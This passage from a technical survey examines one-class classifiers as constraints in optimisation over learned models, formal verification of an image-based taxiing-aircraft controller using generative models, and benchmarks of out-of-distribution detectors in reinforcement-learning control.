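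The same paper puts constant-determinant flows into three existing flow-based detectors, replacing their original flows. The detectors look for faults in photographs of industrial products, using features from pretrained networks. On the MVTec benchmark, the average ROC-AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.908 for one detector and from 0.927 to 0.945 for another, and fell from 0.913 to 0.910 for the third. Results also varied less from run to run. On photographs of candles in a second benchmark, however, ROC-AUC fell by about 0.09 for one detector and 0.12 for another. A constant determinant therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy on average, but these scores measure detection of random anomalies, whereas a solver searches for the worst one.

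The paper also shows that a constant-determinant flow is a kind of one-class classifier. With a Gaussian base of variance ½ around a centre $c$, maximum-likelihood training minimises

$$\text{mean of }\lVert h(v)-c\rVert_2^2\;-\;\log\lvert\det J_h\rvert .$$

The first term is the squared distance from a fixed centre $c$, which a standard one-class classifier also minimises. Without the second term, a classifier can reach zero distance by mapping every input to $c$, and it then accepts every input.

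## One-class classifiers as constraints in optimisation over learned models

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the data without estimating a density inside it. Much of the evidence on such classifiers in solver queries comes from process engineering and operations research, where engineers train a model on recorded data and use an optimiser to find the input with the best predicted outcome. This search can easily lead to inputs that score well only because the model is wrong about them. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), an early version without a constraint on the inputs produced an engine design with negative predicted emissions.

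Limiting each variable to its recorded range doesn't prevent this. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) used these limits as the only constraints when optimising over networks trained on a two-variable test function whose minimum is 0. The points the optimiser chose had an average true value of 2,384, while the best recorded points averaged 2.

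### The one-class SVM

Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, add a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to the optimisation problem. It accepts an input $z$ if

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert z-z_i\rVert_2^2}\;\ge\;\rho .$$

The support vectors $z_i$ are the training points on or outside the learned boundary. Each exponential is a Gaussian kernel centred on one support vector, with a peak height of 1. The engineer chooses $\nu$ and $\gamma$, and training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\rho$.

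The parameter $\nu$ caps each weight at $1/(\nu N)$ for $N$ training points. Since the weights sum to 1, at least a fraction $\nu$ of the training points must be support vectors. Every rejected training point has the maximum weight, so the SVM rejects at most a fraction $\nu$ of the training points.

A larger $\gamma$ makes the kernel narrower. Suppose the only recordings are of a drone hovering at speed 0 and cruising at speed 4, in scaled units. By symmetry both weights are ½, and both points lie on the boundary, so $\rho=\tfrac12(1+e^{-16\gamma})$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the score at speed 2 is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.60, and the SVM accepts every speed between 0 and 4, although none of these was recorded. With $\gamma=0.5$, the score at speed 2 is 0.14 and the threshold is 0.50, so the SVM rejects that speed, but it also rejects everything except an interval less than 0.003 wide beside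 each recorded speed.

The acceptance region is bounded for any kernel width. A weighted average of kernel values can reach $\rho$ only if at least one of them does, so every accepted input lies within $\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)/\gamma}$ of a support vector. The region therefore cannot contain the infinite tubes that an autoencoder can accept.

### Holes, clusters and the convex hull

The convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them, is a constraint that takes less computation. It needs only linear inequalities, but it includes any holes and gaps in the data. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore first examine the shape of the data with persistent homology, which connects points closer than a distance $\epsilon$ and tracks the separate clusters and holes as $\epsilon$ grows. In their illustration, ten isolated points merge into five clusters and then into a single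 ring, whose hole later closes. They treat features that persist over a wide range of $\epsilon$ as real, and use the SVM if these include a hole or several clusters. Otherwise they use the hull. An engineer could use the same analysis to detect when a VeriFlow level set, which has no gaps or holes, is the wrong shape for the data.

They tested both constraints on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each, they trained a small network to imitate a known function and then minimised the network's prediction. The table gives the network's error at the point the optimiser chose. They did no run without a constraint, so the hull is the baseline.

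| Data set | Hole or clusters found | Error with hull | Error with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | no | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | no | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | no | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana-shaped data set, the optimiser moved to the hollow side of the curve, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. Persistent homology cannot detect this kind of gap, because the data have neither a hole nor a second cluster. The paper's rule would therefore have selected the hull for two of the three data sets on which the hull did worst, so using the SVM in every case would be safer.

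The SVM's error of 0.70 on the box with a hole shows that an accepted point can still have a poor prediction. Because of this error, the optimiser chose a point near the top of the box, although the best accepted point was near the bottom.

### Solution times and a control example

With 48 to 103 support vectors, the solving time depended mainly on how Schweidtmann and colleagues formulated the problem. In the full formulation, each support vector adds one variable for its squared distance and one for its kernel value. The two global solvers, BARON and their own MAiNGO, took between 140 seconds and the 1,000-second limit. In the reduced formulation, the solver subdivides only the ranges of the two inputs and derives bounds on all other quantities from them. This cut the time to between 23 and 76 seconds for BARON and under a second for MAiNGO.

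In a closed loop, the starting state determines every later state, so a reduced formulation would subdivide only the starting set, however long the horizon. The bounds would still loosen with each step, as they do in bound propagation. None of the work described here reports this experiment with a one-class SVM.

The same paper's engineering example, a refinery unit that recovers sulfur from waste gas, is closer to control. Two networks predict the concentrations of two sulfur compounds from five gas and air flows, each measured at four times. The roughly 9,000 training samples contained several persistent holes and a separate cluster. The optimiser set one air flow, with the other 19 inputs fixed at recorded values, and in 0.33 seconds found a setting for which the predicted ratio of the two compounds was almost exactly the desired one. Schweidtmann and colleagues had no physical model of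 the plant, so they could not check the prediction or study the closed loop.

### A kernel for linear solvers

A solver for linear arithmetic cannot process the Gaussian kernel. Shang and You (2018), in *A data-driven robust optimization approach to scenario-based stochastic model predictive control*, use a piecewise linear kernel for this reason. The acceptance condition becomes

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert Q(z-z_i)\rVert_1\le\theta ,$$

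with a matrix $Q$ computed from the data and a threshold $\theta$. For eight inputs and 60 support vectors, this takes 480 extra variables and 961 linear inequalities, and adds no cases for the solver to try. But the left side is a convex function, so the acceptance region is convex and fills gaps just as the hull does. The change of kernel removes the main reason for preferring an SVM to the hull.

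Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, tested this kernel on recorded travel times in Chicago to find routes that remain short under the worst travel times the classifier accepts. The routes often contained loops because the acceptance region included negative travel times. After they excluded negative times, two of the ten routes still used one street segment twice, which makes sense only if the accepted times include zero. No recording contained such values, but the solver found them at the edge of the region.

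### Deep SVDD

Their own proposal uses Deep SVDD (support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A network $\varphi$ maps the training data close to a centre $c$, and the detector accepts an input $z$ if $\lVert\varphi(z)-c\rVert_2\le R$.

With ReLU units, each combination of active and inactive neurons gives one convex piece of the acceptance region, described by linear inequalities and the distance constraint. With Euclidean distance, this constraint is quadratic but convex, like one on an autoencoder's squared error. Using the sum of absolute values instead makes the whole problem linear.

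The pieces can be disconnected, so the region can exclude the gaps between them. The region is unbounded if any piece contains a ray along which $\varphi$ doesn't change. For the car with two speed sensors, a network that computes only the difference between the readings would accept 300 m/s on both.

Goerigk and Kurtz prove that finding the worst accepted input is NP-hard. In their experiments with 100 ReLU neurons, they avoided the full search by recording which activation patterns occur in the training data and searching only the input regions that produce those patterns. Even so, problems with 20 uncertain parameters took an average of 1 to 5.5 minutes, including repeated searches.

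A verifier cannot use this shortcut unchanged, because a counterexample may lie in a piece that the detector accepts but that contains no training data. The shortcut becomes sound if the engineer changes the detector to also reject every activation pattern absent from the training data. But listing the possible sequences of patterns becomes impractical over many steps, because 100 patterns per step give $10^{20}$ sequences over ten steps.

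### Isolation forests

An isolation forest consists of trees that split the data by comparing a randomly chosen variable with a random value from within its range. Unusual points tend to be alone after a few splits, so a shallow leaf indicates an anomaly.

Shi and colleagues encode the forest with a binary variable $y_{t,\ell}$ for each leaf $\ell$ of each tree $t$:

$$\sum_{\ell}y_{t,\ell}=1,\qquad y_{t,\ell}=0\ \text{ if leaf }\ell\text{ has depth at most }d .$$

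More linear inequalities confine the input to the selected leaf's box. The acceptance region is a union of boxes, which can leave out holes and gaps.

They compared this constraint with six others on 210 problems with 2 to 10 variables. Relative to range limits alone, the forest reduced the prediction error at the chosen point by 82% on average, the Gaussian SVM by 75% and the hull by 50%. The forest was also much faster than the SVM. On a function of four variables, most problems with the forest took under two seconds. With the SVM and a linear regression model, BARON used nearly the whole hour allowed on all ten problems and solved only two to optimality. On some problems with eight or ten variables, it found no accepted point within the hour.

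The comparison favours the forest in some ways. Shi and colleagues adjusted its depth threshold to the data but left the SVM's $\gamma$ at the software's default. They also centred the data on the true optimum, so any constraint that keeps the optimiser near the middle of the data improves the outcome. In a second experiment, they removed the data around the optimum, and the forest still gave the best true outcome in 14 of 21 settings. But the optimum then lay inside the resulting hole, so a detector could score well on this measure by wrongly accepting points there.

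A verification query would need a few changes to their encoding:

- All splits lie within the recorded range, so a forest that accepts the highest recorded speed, 30 m/s, also accepts 300 m/s if the other variables stay the same. The acceptance condition must therefore include range limits, which Shi and colleagues also use.
- Their inequalities exclude a thin slice of inputs beside each split, because solvers cannot express "strictly less than". This hardly affects an optimum, but a counterexample could lie in the slice. A verifier should let the boxes touch and count the shared edge as part of both.
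- A single tree can reject an input. If each of 100 trees wrongly rejected 1% of familiar inputs independently, the forest would reject 63% of them. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, instead limit the forest's overall anomaly score, which depends on the average depth across the trees.

Parmentier and Vidal search for the smallest change to an input that reverses a classifier's decision, which closely resembles a search for a counterexample. Without an isolation forest as a constraint, their solver returned implausible points close to the original input.

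| Detector | Added to the query at each step | Can exclude gaps | Always bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | one weight per training point, linear | no | yes |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | one exponential per support vector | yes | yes |
| SVM, piecewise linear kernel | linear inequalities for each support vector | no | yes, if $Q$ is invertible |
| Deep SVDD, ReLU | one case distinction per neuron and a distance constraint | yes | no |
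| Isolation forest | one binary variable per leaf | yes | only with range limits |

For a mixed-integer verifier, the isolation forest looks like the most practical of these, although none of the experiments includes a feedback loop.

### Choosing the parameters and preventing collapse

Schweidtmann and colleagues set $\nu=0.03$ because their data contained few outliers. In a closed loop, a 3% false-rejection rate per step would cut short 78% of 50-step trajectories if the errors were independent. Lowering $\nu$ reduces false rejections but gives outliers in the recordings more influence on the boundary. $\nu$ also affects the size of the query. With 10,000 recorded state-action pairs, $\nu=0.03$ produces at least 300 support vectors, and therefore at least 15,000 exponential terms over 50 steps.

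For $\gamma$, they start with a large value and lower it until the number of support vectors stops falling much. This rule is consistent with the kernel they print, but their explanation that a small $\gamma$ causes overfitting is not, because it describes a parameter that grows with the kernel width. They note that choosing $\gamma$ automatically is difficult. An engineer can check the result by counting rejections on held-out trajectories and testing whether the SVM accepts points in known gaps in the data, such as the drone's transition from hover to cruise.

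*Robust Data-Driven Error Compensation for a Battery Model* (2020) likewise reports that both parameters strongly influence a one-class SVM trained on data for a dynamical model. It uses the SVM at run time to phase out a learned correction as the input leaves the training data, so an error in the boundary has a less abrupt effect than it would with the hard threshold in a query.

Deep SVDD has no kernel width, and Goerigk and Kurtz point out that an engineer can change its radius without retraining. Its main weakness is hypersphere collapse, where the network maps all inputs to the centre $c$. In a flow, the determinant term prevents this. Bias terms make collapse easy, since the network can set all its weights to zero and output $c$ through the bias. The original remedy is to fix a nonzero centre in advance and leave out bias terms. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective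 Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, allow biases again by adding one of two terms to the training objective. One injects noise, and the other penalises features whose variance within a training batch falls too low. Both change only the training, so the encoding stays the same size.

A Deep SVDD boundary can be loose even when training avoids collapse. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a Deep SVDD sphere with a large region that contains no training data. A solver can choose any input that the network maps into that region. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) attributes part of the boundary's imprecision to the centre and radius, which Deep SVDD estimates by rules of thumb instead of optimising them.

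### From one optimum to a safety proof

When a global optimiser finishes, it has proved, up to a numerical tolerance, that no accepted input has a better predicted value than the one it returns. If it minimises the predicted distance to an obstacle and the proven minimum is positive, the result is a conditional safety proof for the model. The experiments of Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore show that such proofs are feasible for one small network, one detector and two inputs. Shi and colleagues developed a heuristic to speed up the SVM constraint, but it does not provide this guarantee. It finds good points quickly, which is useful for design, but its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

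Optimisation and verification also reveal different model errors. The errors in the table of eight data sets arose because the optimiser tended to select points where the network was too optimistic. A designer can discover such an error by building or simulating the one chosen optimum. A verifier searches for predicted crashes, so it tends to find points where the model is too pessimistic and miss those where the model wrongly predicts safety. A proof therefore requires a plant model that is accurate throughout the acceptance region, and the low errors that the SVM and the forest achieved at single optima are only indirect evidence of such accuracy.

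## A generative model inside a verified closed loop: the taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) puts a generative model into a feedback loop and proves properties of the whole loop. A simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A neural network takes each image and estimates the crosstrack position $p$ (metres from the centre line) and the heading error $\theta$ (degrees from the runway's direction). A fixed rule, $\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$, converts these estimates into a steering angle.

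The plant consists of two known equations,

$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\tfrac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L=5$ m is the distance between the front and back wheels. The learned part is perception. Nobody can write down which images the camera may deliver at a given position and heading, so a generative model stands in for the camera.

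### Joining the generator and the controller

The generator is conditioned on the state $(p,\theta)$ and also takes two latent variables. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with positions $p$ spread evenly over ±11 m and headings $\theta$ over ±30°. They reduced each image to 8×16 grey pixels. The latent variables are meant to capture what varies at fixed $p$ and $\theta$, mainly how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway and therefore which dashes of the centre line are in view.

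Most verifiers required plain ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator and then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its images. The simpler network's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be connected into one network with four inputs and two outputs, in which the 128 pixels are an intermediate layer. The controller's last two hidden layers have only eight neurons each, so most of the computation needed to bound the joined network comes from the generator.

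### From cells to a guarantee

Katz and colleagues cut the state space into 128×128 = 16,384 rectangular cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For each cell $c$, a verifier computes the smallest and largest value of

$$-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta\quad\text{with}\quad(\hat p,\hat\theta)=h(p,\theta,z),\quad(p,\theta)\in c,\quad z\in[-0.8,0.8]^2,$$

where $h$ is the joined network. It uses bound propagation and keeps splitting the inputs until each value is within $10^{-4}$ of the true optimum. The resulting steering interval holds for every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce there.

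Sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, so substituting the extreme headings and steering angles into the plant equations gives a rectangle that contains all next states. Every cell this rectangle touches counts as a successor. Because $v/L=1$ per second, the heading changes by roughly the steering angle each second. If the steering interval is −5° to −3°, one cell's headings spread over about 2.5° after a second and touch six or seven rows of cells.

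The cells and their successors form a finite graph of the closed loop. To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, an algorithm marks all cells beyond ±10 m, then repeatedly marks every cell with a marked successor until there are no more to mark. No path of any length from an unmarked cell leads off the runway, so the guarantee has no time limit, unlike that of an unrolled query. A second algorithm follows the successors forward from a set of starting cells. If the set of reachable cells stops changing, the aircraft never leaves it.

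Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. For all starts within 10 m of the centre line and with heading errors of at most 10°, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line with small heading errors and stops changing after 16 seconds. Katz and colleagues do not report a running time.

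Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reran the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* and found that it converged at 22 seconds, to 661 cells, or 4% of the state space. The time of convergence is therefore less certain than the convergence itself.

### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues trace the method's looseness to two causes. Within a step, the calculation combines the extreme steering angle with the extreme heading even if the two never occur together. Between steps, it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells.

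To address the first cause, they compose the network with the plant equations and bound the next state directly. Their simplest attempt added the equations as a last layer in α,β-CROWN. It failed because the tool's first loose bound on the steering angle exceeded 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They succeeded by combining an exact method for ReLU networks, which preserves the relation between state and steering, with a linear approximation of the plant and a bound on the approximation's error. To address the second cause, they unroll two steps into one larger network and round only at the end.

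| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Final region | Convergence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 cells | 22 s | not reported |
| Composed, one step | 40 | 383 cells | 22 s | 51 h |
| Composed, two steps | 25 | 240 cells | 26 s | 3,955 h |

The second step shrinks the final region by a further 37% and multiplies the computing time by 77. The extra precision can determine whether a proof succeeds. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway when it starts within 9 m of the centre line.

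Rounding caused more trouble in a second system, a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells, and its generator draws 32×32-pixel images. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. The one-step method proved none of the others safe, not even those where the car is 60 m away and nearly stationary. Such a car moves much less than a cell's width in the 0.05 seconds between control actions, but once it touches the next cell, the method treats that whole cell as reachable. In the graph, the car can therefore creep all the way to the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

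The proof is easier when the controller acts less often, because the car moves further between roundings. Reducing the control rate from 20 to 10 actions per second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, but caused slightly more crashes.

### Continuous time and backward analysis

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect on the aircraft. They could prove 90% of the cells safe with one control action per second, 76% with 10 per second, and 0% with 100 per second.

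They avoid rounding at every control action by treating the control as continuous. For each cell, they fit a linear formula for the steering command and add an uncertainty band to cover the network's deviations from it. A reachability tool for differential equations then computes where the aircraft can go. This gives a safe share of 84%.

The result is a proof only if the network stays inside the band. For about 80% of the cells, two leading verifiers could neither prove nor refute this, and most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit. In a few other cells, the verifiers found outputs about 5% outside the band. Widening the bands by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but the band remains unproven for most cells.

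In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell of the braking system at 20 control actions per second. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. They first searched for crashes by sampling, then bounded the reachable states forwards. If that was inconclusive, they worked backwards from the collision to show that the states reached so far could not lead to it in the remaining time. This backward analysis decided 3,774 of the safe cells, and unrolling decided three.

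The whole run took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of it on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. For comparison, Akinwande and colleagues quote 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues' appendix gives that figure for the easier 10 Hz controller. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Whether the generator covers real images

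Even with tighter bounds, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. The training images came from one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof does not limit how the controller may steer on images outside the generator's range. Because the guarantee depends only on the current state, it applies again if the aircraft is in a safe cell when the images return to that range.

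To judge coverage, Katz and colleagues take each training image $o_i$ with its state $s_i$ and compute the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce,

$$d_i=\min_{z}\lVert G(s_i,z)-o_i\rVert_2 .$$

The verifier solves this minimisation too. The generator's recall is the share of training images with $d_i$ below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

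The recall metric distinguished a good generator from a bad one. Katz and colleagues trained a second network of the same kind as the one that copied the convolutional generator, but trained it directly as a GAN. This second network generated only views between the centre-line dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. The copying network's worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, at a state near the border of the state space.

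The metric uses the training images, so it doesn't test whether the generator covers new ones. A small distance in pixels also doesn't guarantee a small change in steering. Katz and colleagues verify the controller only on generated images, without allowing for the measured distances, so applying the result to real images relies on their similarity to the generated ones.

They also had to cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square, because in their first results the generator often produced images with artefacts near the edges of the range. They report that this did not significantly reduce recall. Cutting the range can still remove realistic images along with the artefacts, which only make a proof harder.

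### Attempts to bound the gap

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turn the gap into an explicit assumption. Let $h(s,\omega)$ now be the real camera image at state $s$ in surroundings $\omega$, such as the lighting. They assume

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\;\inf_{z}\;\lVert h(s,\omega)-G(s,z)\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

so every real image lies within $\epsilon$ of some generated one. The verifier then checks all images within $\epsilon$ of a generated image. If the plant equations are correct, each state that the real system can reach is in the computed set, by induction over the steps, and the proof applies to the real camera.

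The computation is expensive, so Ma and colleagues verify a random sample of $N$ starting states instead of the whole set. If the share $q$ of them is proved safe, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a random start is safe is at least

$$q-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac2\delta}.$$

With all 2,000 of their starts proved safe, this would give at least 97% at 95% confidence. They tested the approach on simulated taxiing, simulated driving and a physical one-tenth-scale car.

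They report no measured value of $\epsilon$, and distances measured on recorded images give only a lower bound for it. A larger $\epsilon$ would be safer but makes the proof harder, since the solver can put all of the deviation on the few pixels that affect the steering most. Calibrating $\epsilon$ on held-out images would at best give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Comparing the controller's actions instead of pixels avoids part of this problem. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image model partly on the difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. The model has no latent variables and generates one image per state. On four simulated systems, its average action error was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower than a conditional GAN's, and the bounds on how well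 a trajectory meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

Some of that tightness may come from leaving out real variation. At a given position and heading, the aircraft's camera may or may not see a centre-line dash, and a model that generates only one image for that state cannot represent both cases. The reported errors are also averages, so they don't bound the worst case.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking system, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°, so readers can tell what range of conditions the proof is meant to cover. Their image models also match held-out images better. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their smallest model for the taxiing aircraft scored 0.867, against 0.849 for Katz and colleagues' generator, which has more than four times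 as many parameters. For the grey braking images, the scores were 0.713 and 0.449.

Akinwande and colleagues set the GAN's latent variables to the middle of their range instead of searching for the closest image, so these scores don't test coverage. Cai and colleagues haven't published their training images, so different scenes may explain part of the difference in scores. Even so, the complete proof for the braking system is about the generator that scored 0.449. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their own models to a real camera either.

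### When the learned part is the plant model

The taxiing loop and a loop with a learned plant model differ in where the learned network acts:

$$s_{t+1}=f\bigl(s_t,\pi(G(s_t,z_t))\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1}=F\bigl(x_t,\pi(x_t)\bigr).$$

In the first loop, $f$ is known, and an error in $G$ affects the aircraft only through the steering angle. Even if the controller receives a meaningless image, the aircraft cannot move more than 5 m in a second. In the second loop, an error in $F$ changes the predicted state directly, and no equation limits the size of that change.

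The generator also gives the verifier a set of images at each state, and the proof holds for the real camera as long as the set is large enough. A plant model with one output gives only one next state, and if that prediction is wrong, the proof doesn't cover the real next state. An engineer could make the plant model produce a set of next states by adding latent variables, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t,z_t)$. If every real next state lies within $\epsilon$ of a state the model can predict, and the verifier enlarges its predictions by $\epsilon$, Ma and colleagues' induction works in the same way.

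That assumption needs data, which the flight simulator could supply because it could place the aircraft at any position and heading. The training images covered the whole grid, with about six images for every ten cells, so Katz and colleagues could do without a detector. A learned plant model needs one because recordings of a real plant usually leave large parts of the state space empty, particularly near crashes, and recall can be computed only for recorded transitions.

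A detector is easy to add to the cell graph as a proof obligation. For each cell, the verifier computes an upper bound on the detector's score over all states in the cell and the actions the controller takes there. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the algorithm marks the cell as unsafe. The usual search then proves, for unlimited time, that the loop is safe and that the detector accepts every state and action it reaches. This takes one detector query per cell. Rounding to whole cells can make the proof fail even when the loop never leaves the region covered by the data.

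The number of cells restricts the approach to small plants. With six state variables and 128 intervals for each, the grid has 4.4 trillion cells. Cai and colleagues' one-step method took about 11 seconds per cell, so the full grid would take more than a million years on one machine. Ten intervals per variable would reduce this to about 130 days, but the rounding would be much coarser.

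## How detectors perform on control data

Most of the evidence on detectors so far comes from images or from optimisation problems without feedback. Reinforcement learning researchers test detectors on closed loops, because they want to notice when a controller meets conditions outside its training. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on simulated flights of LunarLander, a small spacecraft with eight state variables and four actions (fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing).

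The benchmark fits every detector to 30 normal flights of one trained controller, then scores it on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Each fault begins a third of the way through the flight. Five faults alter only the recorded sensor readings. The other four affect the flight itself, so the controller responds to them and the craft reaches different states.

Detector scores can drift during a flight even without a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge, had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 when the developers compared scores before and after the fault. But it also separated early from late steps of normal flights, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81. The developers therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a matching normal flight. With this comparison, the detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

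In the follow-up *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten controllers in each. They kept only the four faults whose strength they could vary reliably in all six. The environments include a two-link pendulum with six state variables, a humanoid robot with 45, and a video game. The table gives the average ROC-AUC of the eight original detectors in both studies, with the inputs used in the follow-up.

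| Detector | Input | Lander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | transition | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Time-series features | window of states | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Kernel density | state | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Ensemble disagreement | state and action | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | state | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | state | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Trajectory divergence | window of states | 0.539 | 0.630 |
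| Cumulative sum | all states so far | 0.495 | 0.740 |

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) draws several predictions of the next state and measures the distance from the observed next state to the nearest prediction. The kernel density detector places a small bump on each training state and adds up the bumps. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average state, scaled by how the data vary in each direction. Most detection scores are higher in the follow-up, probably in part because three of its four faults only corrupt the sensor readings, and those three were easy to detect on the lander.

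### How far the ranking depends on the fault

The next table shows the best detector for each fault on the lander. The last column gives the share of normal steps the detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the steps after the fault.

| Fault | Best detector | ROC-AUC | Normal steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
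| Readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Stuck engine command | kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |
| Scaling that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |

No detector was best on every fault. PEDM and two others were each best on at least one fault but nearly useless on at least one other. At the 95% setting, PEDM rejected up to 88% of normal steps, and the other two rejected up to 95%. The autoencoder, the ensemble and the Mahalanobis distance were not best on any fault.

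Detection performance depends on the strength of a fault as much as on its kind. PEDM reached the 0.927 in the table when the developers made all movements 2.2 times as large, but only 0.608 when they made them 15% larger. Rankings also depend on which detectors are compared. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensembles performed best, but they compared only three methods, all based on uncertainty.

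### A changed plant and an unfamiliar state

Most of these faults change the plant or its sensors, which cannot happen in a verification query because the plant model $F$ is fixed. The detector has to identify states and actions for which $F$ lacks data, so PEDM's lead is weak evidence of how well it would work in verification. A query also contains no observed next state, so PEDM could only compare $F$ with a second learned model, as an autoencoder that scores whole transitions does.

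The kernel density detector, the Mahalanobis distance, the autoencoder and ensemble disagreement need only the current state, or the state and action, so their scores remain meaningful in a verification query. On the lander, all four averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. The stuck engine command is the most relevant fault for them because it drives the craft into states that normal flights don't visit. Even the best detector, kernel density, would have to reject half of all normal steps to catch 95% of the steps after this fault. Some of its misses may not be errors, since the benchmark labels every step after the fault as anomalous, even when the craft is still in a familiar state.

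Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) test the detection of unfamiliar states separately from the detection of changed plants in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and its score is the reconstruction error. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments and left the plant unchanged in half of the episodes. In those, the detector had to distinguish frequently visited states from rare ones, such as unusually high speeds.

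| Environment | Unfamiliar states | Unfamiliar states, dropout method | Changed plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 |

All figures are ROC-AUC. The dropout method is an older detector that estimates a network's uncertainty by randomly switching off neurons. It came close to the autoencoders in two environments and beat them on the pendulum, so modelling transitions brings no clear advantage on unfamiliar states. Prashant and colleagues chose rare states whose next state was also hard to predict, so the test doesn't separate rarity from unpredictability. Their detector doesn't take the action as input, so it works only while the controller stays the same.

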